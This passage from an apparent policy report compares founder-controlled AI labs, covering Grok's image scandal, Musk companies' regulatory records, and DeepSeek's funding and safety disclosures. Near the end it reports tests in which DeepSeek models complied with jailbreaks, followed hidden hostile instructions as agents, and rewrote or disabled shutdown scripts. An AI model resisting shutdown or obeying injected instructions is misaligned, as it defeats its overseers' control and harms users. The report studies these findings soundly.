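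Grok's link to a social network explains more. Most chatbots answer one person in private, but Grok also replies publicly on X. The instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts also told Grok to keep its replies engaging. Public replies gave strangers photographs to edit and an audience, which explains much of the scale. The link to X does not explain the missing limits, because xAI could have offered image editing there and still refused from the start to undress people. Meta also has social networks, an image generator and a controlling founder, but its image tools have caused no known scandal of this size.

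There is good evidence, some of it from xAI itself, that the company deliberately positioned Grok as a permissive product. It advertised the spicy mode. In a 2026 lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, its lawyers wrote that Grok answers "without regard to political correctness", as Mealey's reported in *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*. A lab without a controlling founder can also see a market in sexual content. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would allow erotica for verified adults, but later postponed it. Written erotica for adults is much less dangerous, though, than a tool that undresses strangers in photographs.

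This explanation is compatible with founder control, because Musk set the product position and nobody else at the company could change it. The contrast with Meta suggests that the founder's own views matter more than the voting arrangement, as the spread hypothesis predicts. xAI's response once the harm was visible fits the weakening hypothesis. The company took 16 hours to stop the antisemitic posts, which embarrassed it and had no commercial use. It took more than two weeks to place even partial limits on image editing for all users, a feature it was promoting and Musk reportedly wanted less restricted.

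CCDH estimated that Grok was producing about 270,000 sexualized images a day during that time. A safety chief with the authority to switch off one tool could have prevented most of them without reopening the argument over how outspoken Grok should be. No one at xAI except Musk is known to have had that authority.

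## How Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X have dealt with safety regulators

Musk's other companies have dealt with safety regulators for much longer than xAI has. They include Tesla, SpaceX, X and Neuralink, which implants electrodes in people's brains. Some of their activities need a government agency's permission in advance, while officials can only investigate and punish others afterward. AI developers hardly ever need permission to release a model, so it matters whether Musk's companies behave better when they need permission first.

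Musk does not control the four companies equally:

| Company | Musk's position | Main safety regulators | Permission needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Chief executive and largest shareholder, with well under half of the votes | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Not in the US; yes in Europe |
| SpaceX | Chief executive, with a large majority of the votes | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA); NASA, for its own astronauts | Yes, for launches |
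| Neuralink | Co-founder; voting terms not public | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Yes, for human trials |
| X | Owner from October 2022; now part of SpaceX | Federal Trade Commission (FTC); European Commission | No |

### Tesla's check on Musk's tweets

In August 2018 Musk tweeted that he could take Tesla private at $420 a share and had secured funding. The SEC (2018), which regulates US securities markets, charged him with fraud, alleging that he had not discussed specific terms with any possible backer. He and Tesla settled in September without admitting or denying the allegations, and each paid $20 million. The settlement also required Musk to step down as chairman for at least three years, and Tesla to appoint an independent chairman and two new independent directors and set up a committee to oversee what he told investors.

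The SEC case concerned investors' money rather than road safety, but it was an attempt to give a Musk company the kind of internal check that xAI lacks. Tesla's lawyers were supposed to approve any tweet that might matter to shareholders before Musk posted it. Within five months the SEC asked a judge to hold him in contempt for tweeting a production forecast without approval, and the two sides then agreed on a clearer list of topics that needed approval. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the SEC had since complained about two more unapproved tweets. Tesla answered that its policy did not cover them. Musk tried for years to end the arrangement, until the Supreme Court turned down his appeal in April 2024.

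Tesla's lawyers had to approve tweets by Elon Musk, their own chief executive. Their review was unreliable even though outside shareholders owned most of Tesla and the company had an independent chair after the settlement.

### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also handles city streets. The driver has to supervise both. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it later finds a defect.

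NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 211 of them, the front of the car struck something in its path, and 13 of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. For 109 crashes, investigators could work out when an attentive driver would first have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, that was at least five seconds before the crash. Many of the drivers had satisfied Tesla's system for checking that they were paying attention, so investigators concluded that the system was too weak.

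Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 by sending them a software update that added more warnings. By January 2026 it had updated 98.8% of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit come close to that rate. But NHTSA had opened a second inquiry in 2024 into whether the update was good enough.

NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" because Autopilot combined weak driver monitoring with few limits on where drivers could use it. The agency did not base this on crash rates, which are hard to compare. Teslas can report crashes over the cellular network, while most competitors rely on customer complaints, so Tesla's count may look worse because it is more complete. But Tesla mostly receives data when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The crash rates Tesla publishes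 to show that Autopilot is safe therefore leave out most crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, made a fairer comparison in March 2024 by running the same tests on 14 driver-assistance systems from different carmakers. It rated the safeguards of 11 poor, including those of both Tesla systems, which ran software from before the recall. Inadequate monitoring was therefore common in the industry, but Tesla made it more dangerous by letting drivers use Autopilot on roads the system could not handle.

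At least one defect in FSD was deliberate. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars that it had programmed to roll slowly through some stop signs, which is illegal. A year later it recalled about 363,000 because FSD could behave dangerously at intersections. NHTSA has since opened or closed several other cases:

| Subject | Evidence | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FSD in glare, fog or dust | Nine incidents, one death | Moved to the stage before a possible recall, March 2026 |
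| FSD running red lights or driving the wrong way | 58 incidents, 23 injuries | Investigation opened October 2025 |
| Moving a parked car by phone | About 100 minor crashes, no injuries | Closed April 2026 |
| Loss of power steering | Owners' complaints; about 376,000 cars | Closed June 2026, after a recall |
| Sudden acceleration from an electronic fault | A petition covering 2.2 million cars | Denied December 2026 |
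| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | A petition with links to three videos | Under review since October 2026 |

The glare case gives the most detail about how Tesla responds to a problem. Tesla reported a fatal November 2023 crash on June 27, 2024, seven months later, and began work on a software fix the next day. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's own analysis found that the fix might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. NHTSA also suspected that it had not heard about every crash, because Tesla had trouble identifying them in its own data. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026).

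The figures on traffic violations come from the document NHTSA issued to open that case, so they are reports the agency had not yet examined. The evidence for the school-zone complaint is even weaker, since NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes.

Regulators have also cleared Tesla or accepted its fixes. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the parking feature had caused only minor damage. Tesla repaired the power steering with a remote update, according to Quartz (2026). *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reported that the agency found no link between the supposed electronic fault and the incidents, and thought drivers had probably made mistakes such as pressing the wrong pedal. Autopilot is not always at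 fault in crashes that happen while it is on. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Outsiders often cannot tell what kind of crash occurred because Tesla has the federal crash reports redacted. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, described two deaths involving Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes, and Tesla had redacted the reasons they were stopped. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, encountered similar redactions in November. The rules allow companies to claim such details are confidential, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, leaves its crash descriptions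 readable in the same database. Tesla's choice resembles xAI's silence about the tests for Grok 4.

Tesla also makes safety claims that others dispute. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) sent a letter accusing the company of promoting FSD with misleading statistics, citing a Reuters investigation. That is a politician's allegation, but regulators had objected to similar claims before. In 2018, NHTSA gave the Model 3 five stars in every category of its crash tests, then told Tesla to stop advertising that the car had the lowest probability of injury of any the agency had ever tested. NHTSA said its results do not support comparisons between cars of very different weights.

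The number of recalls is a poor measure of a carmaker's safety, because a company that looks hard for defects will recall more cars than one that ignores them. Tesla recalled nearly 3 million vehicles in August 2026 because their doors might be hard to open after a crash (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*), but Ford issued more than 150 recalls in 2025, a record for any carmaker. Software fixes can also fail at companies that Musk does not run. CBT News reported in November 2026 that NHTSA was examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of their violations around school buses came after Waymo had finished a fix.

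### The Florida verdict and the dispute over Tesla's marketing

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third to blame and ordered it to pay $243 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that $200 million of that was punitive damages, and that Tesla had reportedly refused to settle for $60 million. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible, a defense that has some force because he had been pressing the accelerator.

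The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) led business groups in asking the appeals court to throw the verdict out, arguing that it would require carmakers to adopt safety features that were not standard in the industry. Even if the verdict stands, it will cost Tesla about one day of its 2025 revenue, more than seven years after the crash.

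California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could threaten Tesla more directly, because it licenses carmakers and dealers and could stop Tesla's sales in the state. In November 2023 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and with a website claim that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the First Amendment protected them, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reported.

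An administrative judge ruled against Tesla in a California false advertising case and proposed a 30-day suspension of its licenses. In December 2025 the California DMV upheld the ruling but gave the company 60 days to change its marketing. On February 17, 2026, the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using the word Autopilot to sell cars in the state. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of FSD. After complying, Tesla sued to overturn the finding, saying it unfairly portrayed the company as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

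### SpaceX and its launch licenses

SpaceX needs an FAA license for every launch. Before flying a Starship prototype in December 2020, it asked the FAA to waive its limit on public risk, because in some weather the blast from an explosion could travel further and break windows. The FAA refused. SpaceX launched anyway, and the rocket exploded on landing without hurting anyone. The Verge later obtained a letter in which the head of the FAA's space office told the company that its conduct was "inconsistent with a strong safety culture". The FAA halted testing at the site until SpaceX had investigated and changed its procedures, but did not fine the company. The next prototype flew eight weeks after the first.

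The first launch of the complete Starship, in April 2023, did have a license. The engines tore up the concrete pad and threw debris across hundreds of acres, and the system for destroying a stray rocket took about 40 seconds to work. Again, nobody was hurt. The FAA grounded Starship and closed the investigation in September with a list of 63 corrective actions, including a stronger pad and more tests of the destruct system. SpaceX received a new license in November, and the rebuilt pad survived the next launch.

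Requiring permission in advance restrains a company only if the agency is willing to refuse it. In January 2025 another Starship broke up and scattered debris over the Caribbean, forcing airliners to divert. The FAA allowed the next launch in March, before it had finished investigating, and that rocket broke up too. Musk was then a senior adviser to President Trump, which is an obvious reason to doubt that FAA officials felt free to refuse, though it does not prove that he influenced the decision.

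SpaceX has also broken the terms of its licenses on routine flights. In 2023 the FAA proposed a fine of $175,000 because the company had not sent it data on possible collisions in orbit before a launch the previous August, according to the FAA (2023). In September 2024 the agency proposed another $633,009 for two launches in the summer of 2023, and the FAA (2024) itemized the violations:

| Launch | What SpaceX did without approval | Proposed fine |
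|---|---|---|
| June 18, 2023 | Used a new control room | $175,000 |
| June 18, 2023 | Skipped a check of readiness two hours before liftoff | $175,000 |
| July 28, 2023 | Used a new fuel storage site | $283,009 |

In each case SpaceX had applied for the change a few weeks earlier and went ahead without waiting for an answer. Musk called the fines "More lawfare" (Fortune, 2024) and said SpaceX would sue the FAA for overreach (*FAA plans to fine SpaceX $630,000 for alleged launch violations*). SpaceX told Congress that the FAA was too slow to approve minor changes that did not affect public safety.

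The alleged violations affected about 2% of the 96 Falcon rockets SpaceX launched in 2023. The FAA proposed larger fines, totaling $3.1 million, against Boeing, which has no controlling founder, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. These included the blowout of a door plug in mid-flight and interference with the independence of safety officials. The two totals don't show which company is more careful, because Boeing builds airliners under different rules and the size of a fine depends partly on the legal maximum.

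### Reliable rockets and injured workers

Falcon 9 is one of the most reliable rockets ever built. By the end of 2025 it had flown more than 550 times and lost its main payload on three missions, once in an explosion on the pad before liftoff. That is a loss rate of about 0.5%. Europe's Ariane 5 failed outright on 2 of its 117 flights, or 1.7%. Atlas V, an American competitor, had not lost a payload in about 100 flights, but a rocket as reliable as Falcon 9 would have a better than even chance of flying that many times without a loss.

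SpaceX had also flown 12 crews for NASA by then without a death or serious injury. NASA was the customer, and it also decided whether the capsule was fit to carry its astronauts. It certified the design only after years of tests, including one in 2019 that destroyed an empty capsule on the ground. NASA also reviewed the safety culture at SpaceX and Boeing after Musk smoked marijuana during a podcast in 2018. Boeing worked under the same program, but its Starliner capsule had so many thruster problems on its first crewed flight, in 2024, that NASA brought it home empty and returned the two astronauts in a SpaceX capsule. NASA's oversight therefore did not guarantee success, and SpaceX deserves much of the credit for its own record.

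SpaceX has a poor record on worker safety. Reuters documented at least 600 injuries there between 2014 and 2023 that the company had not made public, along with one death. At its Starship site in Texas, the company reported 5.9 injuries per 100 workers for 2023, compared with an industry average of 0.8 for building space vehicles. That comparison is somewhat unfair because SpaceX was also putting up buildings and launch towers there, but the rate was also more than twice the average of about 2.3 for US construction firms. Workplace inspectors do not approve a factory before it opens, and their fines are small, including $7,000 for the death at SpaceX.

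A failed launch costs SpaceX a rocket and perhaps a customer, so the company has a commercial reason to prevent one. An injured worker costs it far less. Tesla has a similar incentive to make cars that protect people in a crash, because buyers look at crash-test ratings, and a weaker one to stop drivers from trusting Autopilot too much. Musk's companies can be very good at safety when failure is expensive for them. This explains their record better than a general indifference to safety does, but it is less reassuring for AI, because most of the harm from a misused model falls on people who never bought it.

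### Neuralink had to wait

Neuralink asked the FDA in early 2022 for permission to test its brain implant in people. The agency refused, according to Reuters, because it was worried about the lithium battery, the implant's thin wires moving through the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device safely. Reuters found that the FDA turns down about a third of such applications the first time. After more work, Neuralink received permission in May 2023 and implanted the device in its first patient in January 2024.

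Some of the wires then pulled back out of the patient's brain, and the implant lost part of its function. Neuralink adjusted the software and changed how surgeons placed the wires in the next patient. Reuters reported that the company had already seen the problem in animals and that the FDA knew about it. The FDA's review had not removed this risk, but it kept the trial small, so the flaw affected one informed volunteer.

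Neuralink's animal tests drew more serious accusations. In 2022, current and former employees told Reuters that Musk's demands for speed had led to botched experiments and needless deaths, and that the company had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018. The US Department of Agriculture investigated and reported in 2023 that it had found only one breach of animal-welfare law, a 2019 incident, reported by Neuralink itself, in which staff used an unapproved glue on a monkey's brain. The law does not limit how many animals a company may kill, so this finding does not show that the employees were wrong about the rushed work. In June 2023, a month after the FDA allowed the human trial, its inspectors also found gaps in the laboratory's records and quality controls.

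An animal-rights group also accused Neuralink of transporting contaminated implants unsafely. Transport inspectors instead found that the company had failed to register as a carrier of hazardous material and had packed some flammable waste improperly, and they fined it $2,480.

### X after Musk bought it

In May 2022, Twitter, as X was then called, agreed to pay $150 million in an FTC case for using phone numbers and email addresses to target advertisements after telling users it wanted them for security. It also accepted an order to run a privacy program and let independent assessors examine it. The order still applied when Musk bought the company in October 2022, and within two weeks the executives in charge of privacy, information security and compliance had all resigned.

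In December 2022 Musk wanted to give several journalists full access to Twitter's internal records. Employees worried that this would break the company's FTC order, so they restricted the journalists' access and looked up files for them. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, described this to Congress in 2024 and said the employees had been right to be concerned. Although Musk had almost complete control of the company, his staff were able to limit what he had asked for, and they could point to a legal duty he had no power to cancel. No comparable order covered Grok's image tools.

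Musk cut about 80% of Twitter's total staff by the spring of 2023. Australia's online safety regulator obtained figures from the company for the staff who dealt with abuse and safety:

| Group | Reduction, October 2022 to May 2023 |
|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 80% |
| Content moderators employed directly | 52% |
| Content moderators employed by contractors | 12% |

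Musk cut X's safety staff less than its other staff, but he removed most of the safety engineers who could change how the product worked. X told the regulator that it had become 20% slower to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% slower to respond to reports of hateful direct messages. Slower responses are evidence of weaker moderation, but they do not measure how much more abuse users saw.

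On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X had misled users by selling the blue checkmarks that once marked verified accounts, failed to keep a usable public archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted data. Musk responded that the EU should be abolished, and X challenged the fine in court. On the same day, the Commission closed a case against TikTok under the same advertising archive rule because TikTok had promised to fix its archive.

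### Does advance approval work better than later punishment?

A simple count of violations would suggest that it does not. SpaceX launched after the FAA had refused its waiver, used facilities that the agency had not yet approved, and failed to submit data before another launch. But a company can break the terms of a license only if it needs one. Tesla broke no rule by selling Autopilot before anyone had checked whether it kept drivers alert. It is more useful to ask how long a problem lasted, and whether the company kept using the product in the meantime:

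| Problem | Time to a correction or penalty | In use meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| *Advance approval* | | |
| Neuralink's battery, wires and removal | More than a year | No |
| Starship's launch pad and destruct system | 7 months | No |
| A leak that caused Falcon 9's failure in July 2024 | About 2 weeks | No |
| *Later punishment* | | |
| Autopilot's weak monitoring of drivers | 28 months from the start of the investigation | Yes |
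| Tesla's marketing in California | 57 months from the first advertisements cited | Yes |
| X's checkmarks and advertising archive | 24 months from the start of formal proceedings to the fine | Yes |

When a company needs a regulator's approval in advance, it loses money during a delay, so it has a reason to fix the problem quickly. Without that requirement, a delay harms the public, and the company can profit from arguing with the regulator. Part of the difference also comes from how easy the problems are to see. A rocket explosion is obvious, but NHTSA had to study hundreds of crashes to show that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention. Six cases from four industries are also too few for a firm conclusion.

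Tesla began giving FSD to US customers in October 2020 and fixed problems as they came up, but in Europe it had to apply for approval first. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was still reviewing the system in March 2026, according to CBT News. European drivers therefore did not have FSD during the years when it rolled through stop signs, and they also went without any benefits it had. RDW has since approved the system, but Popa reported that its file on the decision is sealed, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the review was.

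The American system let Tesla certify for itself that even a radically new design, the Cybercab taxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met every federal safety standard. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit that same day, with the taxis already on the road, partly to examine whether Tesla had decided that some of the standards did not apply.

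Punishment after the fact can also work if the regulator can stop the business. Tesla argued with California for two years about its marketing, then changed it within about two months of being given a deadline backed by the threat of suspension. In August 2024 a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X nationwide after Musk refused to suspend certain accounts or appoint a legal representative. Within six weeks X had done both, paid about $5 million in fines and come back online. xAI restricted Grok's images in January 2026, also after national bans.

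Advance approval is weak when the approver is not independent. Tesla's lawyers could not reliably hold back Musk's tweets, while the FDA held back Neuralink for more than a year. The record therefore supports a narrower pattern than the one about timing. Musk's companies usually comply when an outsider can quickly halt something valuable, and they are more likely to resist when the worst outcome is a fine they can easily afford.

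### What the record can predict about xAI

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the FDA or of a launch license, since California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice require documents but not approval. xAI's position is therefore more like Tesla's in the United States, or X's, than Neuralink's. If xAI behaved like Tesla and X, it would release products quickly, disclose information late or incompletely, and make corrections after public trouble, which is roughly what it has done with Grok.

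xAI did need one ordinary permit, for air pollution, and its conduct resembled SpaceX's. In 2024 it began running gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, without a permit, arguing that temporary turbines did not need one for their first 364 days. The county health department accepted this argument, and in July 2025 it issued a permit for 15 turbines. An environmental group had counted as many as 35 at the site that spring. xAI may have stayed within the rules as the county read them, but it chose the reading that let it start immediately.

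Musk's share of the votes explains little of the variation in his companies' safety records. He has the least voting power at Tesla, which has one of the longest records of disputes with safety regulators, and a large majority at SpaceX, whose rockets are among the safest in the world. Tesla's directors and outside shareholders could have insisted on better driver monitoring but are not known to have done so. An ordinary board at xAI might therefore have made less difference than the weakening hypothesis suggests, at least with Musk as chief executive. Alternatively, he may have enough influence at Tesla to make it founder-controlled in practice. In either case, his share of the votes is not enough to show whether anyone can restrain him.

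Inferring much about dangerous AI capabilities from cars and rockets is risky. Car crashes leave physical evidence, and regulators can count them and compare the total with miles driven. An attack planned with a model's help may leave no evidence linking it to the model's developer, and there is no agreed measure of usage for calculating a rate of harm. SpaceX engineers learned by blowing up empty prototypes at a remote site. xAI can also test a model privately, but once millions of people are using it, a failure can spread before anyone has investigated the first case.

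SpaceX and xAI also differ in their management and competition. Gwynne Shotwell has run SpaceX's daily operations since 2008, while most of xAI's co-founders left within three years. Experienced managers may account for some of Falcon 9's reliability, and xAI did not acquire their habits just by becoming part of the same company. SpaceX also leads its market by a wide margin, so it can ground a rocket for two weeks without losing its lead, while xAI has been trying to catch up with stronger competitors for most of the time Grok has existed.

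This record is a fair guide to how Musk would treat an AI regulator, but it says little about how likely Grok is to cause a disaster. If a government could hold back a new model until independent testers had examined it, SpaceX's history suggests that Musk would publicly attack the agency and sometimes release a model without permission, but would wait for approval in most cases.

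## DeepSeek: a lab paid for by its founder's hedge fund

Liang Wenfeng founded and controls the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which he initially funded through a hedge fund he had started years earlier. The lab took no money from outside investors until June 2026, so its first three years are the best available evidence of what a founder does with an AI lab when no investor can press for a return.

### How a trading firm paid for the lab

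In 2015, Liang co-founded High-Flyer, a Hangzhou firm that uses machine learning to trade Chinese shares. At its peak in 2021, it managed more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) for clients. The firm used its own income to buy computers, including a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips that reportedly cost 1 billion yuan. It bought most of the chips before October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. When Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company in July 2023, it already had chips, engineers and a parent with a research budget.

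In May 2023 Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that he had talked to possible investors. He said many venture capitalists were wary of paying for research because they had to sell their stakes eventually and wanted a product soon. He thought a lab that put research first would struggle to get their money. The terms he wanted were hardly on offer, so going without venture capital was only partly his choice. He also said High-Flyer had enough money for research and could redirect some of the several hundred million yuan it gave to charity each year. In July 2024 he said that he had no plans to raise funds, and that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

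High-Flyer was a successful trading firm and could afford DeepSeek's early models. DeepSeek calculated that the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost $5.6 million at rental prices for the chips. That figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips.

### Outside money without votes

DeepSeek raised money from outsiders twice in 2026:

| | June | October–November |
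|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Company's value afterward | About 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Liang's own contribution | About 20 billion yuan | None reported |
| Tencent, an internet company | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL, a battery maker, and related investors | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
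| Share from state-owned investors | 2% | 27% |

Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang was the largest investor in the June round. At a meeting in May, he had told investors that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent, and nothing else. The figures for the state's share of each round come from 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which also reported that DeepSeek doubled its target for the second round because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended. Liang supplied about 13% of the money from the two rounds together, so DeepSeek went from founder funding to mostly outside funding in less than half a year.

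Liang kept control by putting nearly all the outside money from both rounds into limited partnerships that own shares in DeepSeek. The investors share in the gains but have no votes, as 郑 (2026) explained in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The partnership from the second round owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. Its managing partner is a company that holds 0.0001% of the partnership, and Liang owns 99% of that company.

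In the first round, only a national AI fund invested directly. It put in about 1 billion yuan each time, so it owns less than half a percent of DeepSeek.

Liang owned about 84% of DeepSeek in early 2025, according to company records. After the second round he owned an estimated 67.42%, directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). With the second partnership's votes he controls about 85% of the total, and the first partnership's probably take him past 90%. His control wedge (voting share minus ownership share) is therefore between 17 and 24 percentage points, roughly half of Musk's at SpaceX. Liang bears about two-thirds of any loss in the company's value, so he has a much stronger financial reason than Musk or Zuckerberg to avoid commercial mistakes, though not to avoid harming outsiders.

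DeepSeek's investors can still refuse to fund another round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that attention had turned to whether DeepSeek could deliver commercial results. The company has hired CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, to prepare a listing in Shanghai. According to 鞭牛士's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026), Liang wants to offer researchers better stock awards because richer companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have been hiring them away.

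### What DeepSeek published about safety

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, with open weights, so anyone could download, run and change the model. A month earlier, the lab had joined 16 other Chinese companies in promising to test models for risks and be more open about them. The paper that came with R1 described training the model to be harmless, but gave no results from safety tests.

Within two weeks of R1's release, researchers at Cisco tested it with an automated jailbreak and 50 harmful prompts, and it answered all of them. Meta's largest open-weight model answered 96% and OpenAI's o1-preview 26%. In April, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and that it could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on other companies' models.

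In January 2024 DeepSeek published results from about 2,400 safety questions for an earlier model, DeepSeek LLM, but its first detailed safety results for R1 came with peer review. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the revised R1 paper, appeared in *Nature* on September 17, after referees had asked for more about safety. That was 240 days after the model's release, compared with 42 days for the Grok 4 card. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes tests in several languages and against jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and higher with an added risk control system. It also admitted that jailbreaks could extract workable plans for making explosives and that further training could remove the model's protections. Those warnings would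 have been more useful at release, because DeepSeek could not recall the copies people had downloaded since.

DeepSeek did not continue the practice with its next major model, V4, which it released in preview on April 24, 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has sections on Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but none on safety.

### The American evaluation

On September 30, 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents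 built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow hostile instructions hidden in the material they were working with. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as an American victory over "adversary AI." One test counted misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which was likely to favor American models. The jailbreak result is harder to dismiss, because DeepSeek had acknowledged the weakness in its own paper two weeks earlier. Open weights alone don't seem to explain the gap, since gpt-oss has them too.

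The center has also reported results in DeepSeek's favor. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found the larger V4 model cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, though about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluation covered ability and cost, not safeguards.

### What Chinese and independent testers found

DeepSeek upgraded V4 Pro on August 13, 2026, and paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to assess the new version. The results appeared on November 25, 15 weeks after the release. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and gave up any right to review or block the findings, which is better than a company assessing its own model. Concordia AI could test the model only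 through DeepSeek's developer interface.

Its overall verdict was favorable. The August version was much safer than the April one, and its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. The August version could help someone find and exploit a software flaw but could not carry out a complete attack alone. On some biology tests, it scored above the human baseline.

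When testers adapted their jailbreaks to V4 Pro's replies, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, the extra filters placed around a model, recovered 18 to 47 points. In tests of whether the model would let someone turn it off, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Anyone who downloads V4 Pro can leave the guardrails off. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, noted that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

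Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, tested a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, without money or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported the results on October 28, 11 days after that version's release. After a warning that shutdown was near, the model disabled its shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Both groups found that the models often seemed to recognize that they were being tested, so the shutdown figures may not predict ordinary behavior.

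Results from two testers in Beijing, one of them paid by DeepSeek, support the main American finding that safeguards fail under pressure.

### Was it Liang's choice?

Comparing DeepSeek with other Chinese labs helps separate Liang's decisions from his circumstances. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has raised money from venture funds and large technology companies. Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public in Hong Kong. All three release open weights and work under the same laws and American chip restrictions as DeepSeek.

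Labs with outside investors also release open weights. Zhipu and Alibaba released open-weight models in 2023, before DeepSeek had released any. Liang had his own reasons for openness. He told 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy would not keep OpenAI ahead for long, and that publishing earned a lab respect and helped it attract talent. R1's success also encouraged other labs, including Moonshot, to open their best models. Founder funding may have let DeepSeek commit to openness earlier and more fully than those labs, but their investors did not stop them from following.

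DeepSeek started a price war in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance cut their own prices within weeks. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said it still charged slightly more than its costs. Scarce chips gave its engineers a strong reason to save computing power. With very long inputs, its V4 Pro model needs only 27% of the computation per word fragment that the previous model needed, and a tenth of the memory for storing earlier text.

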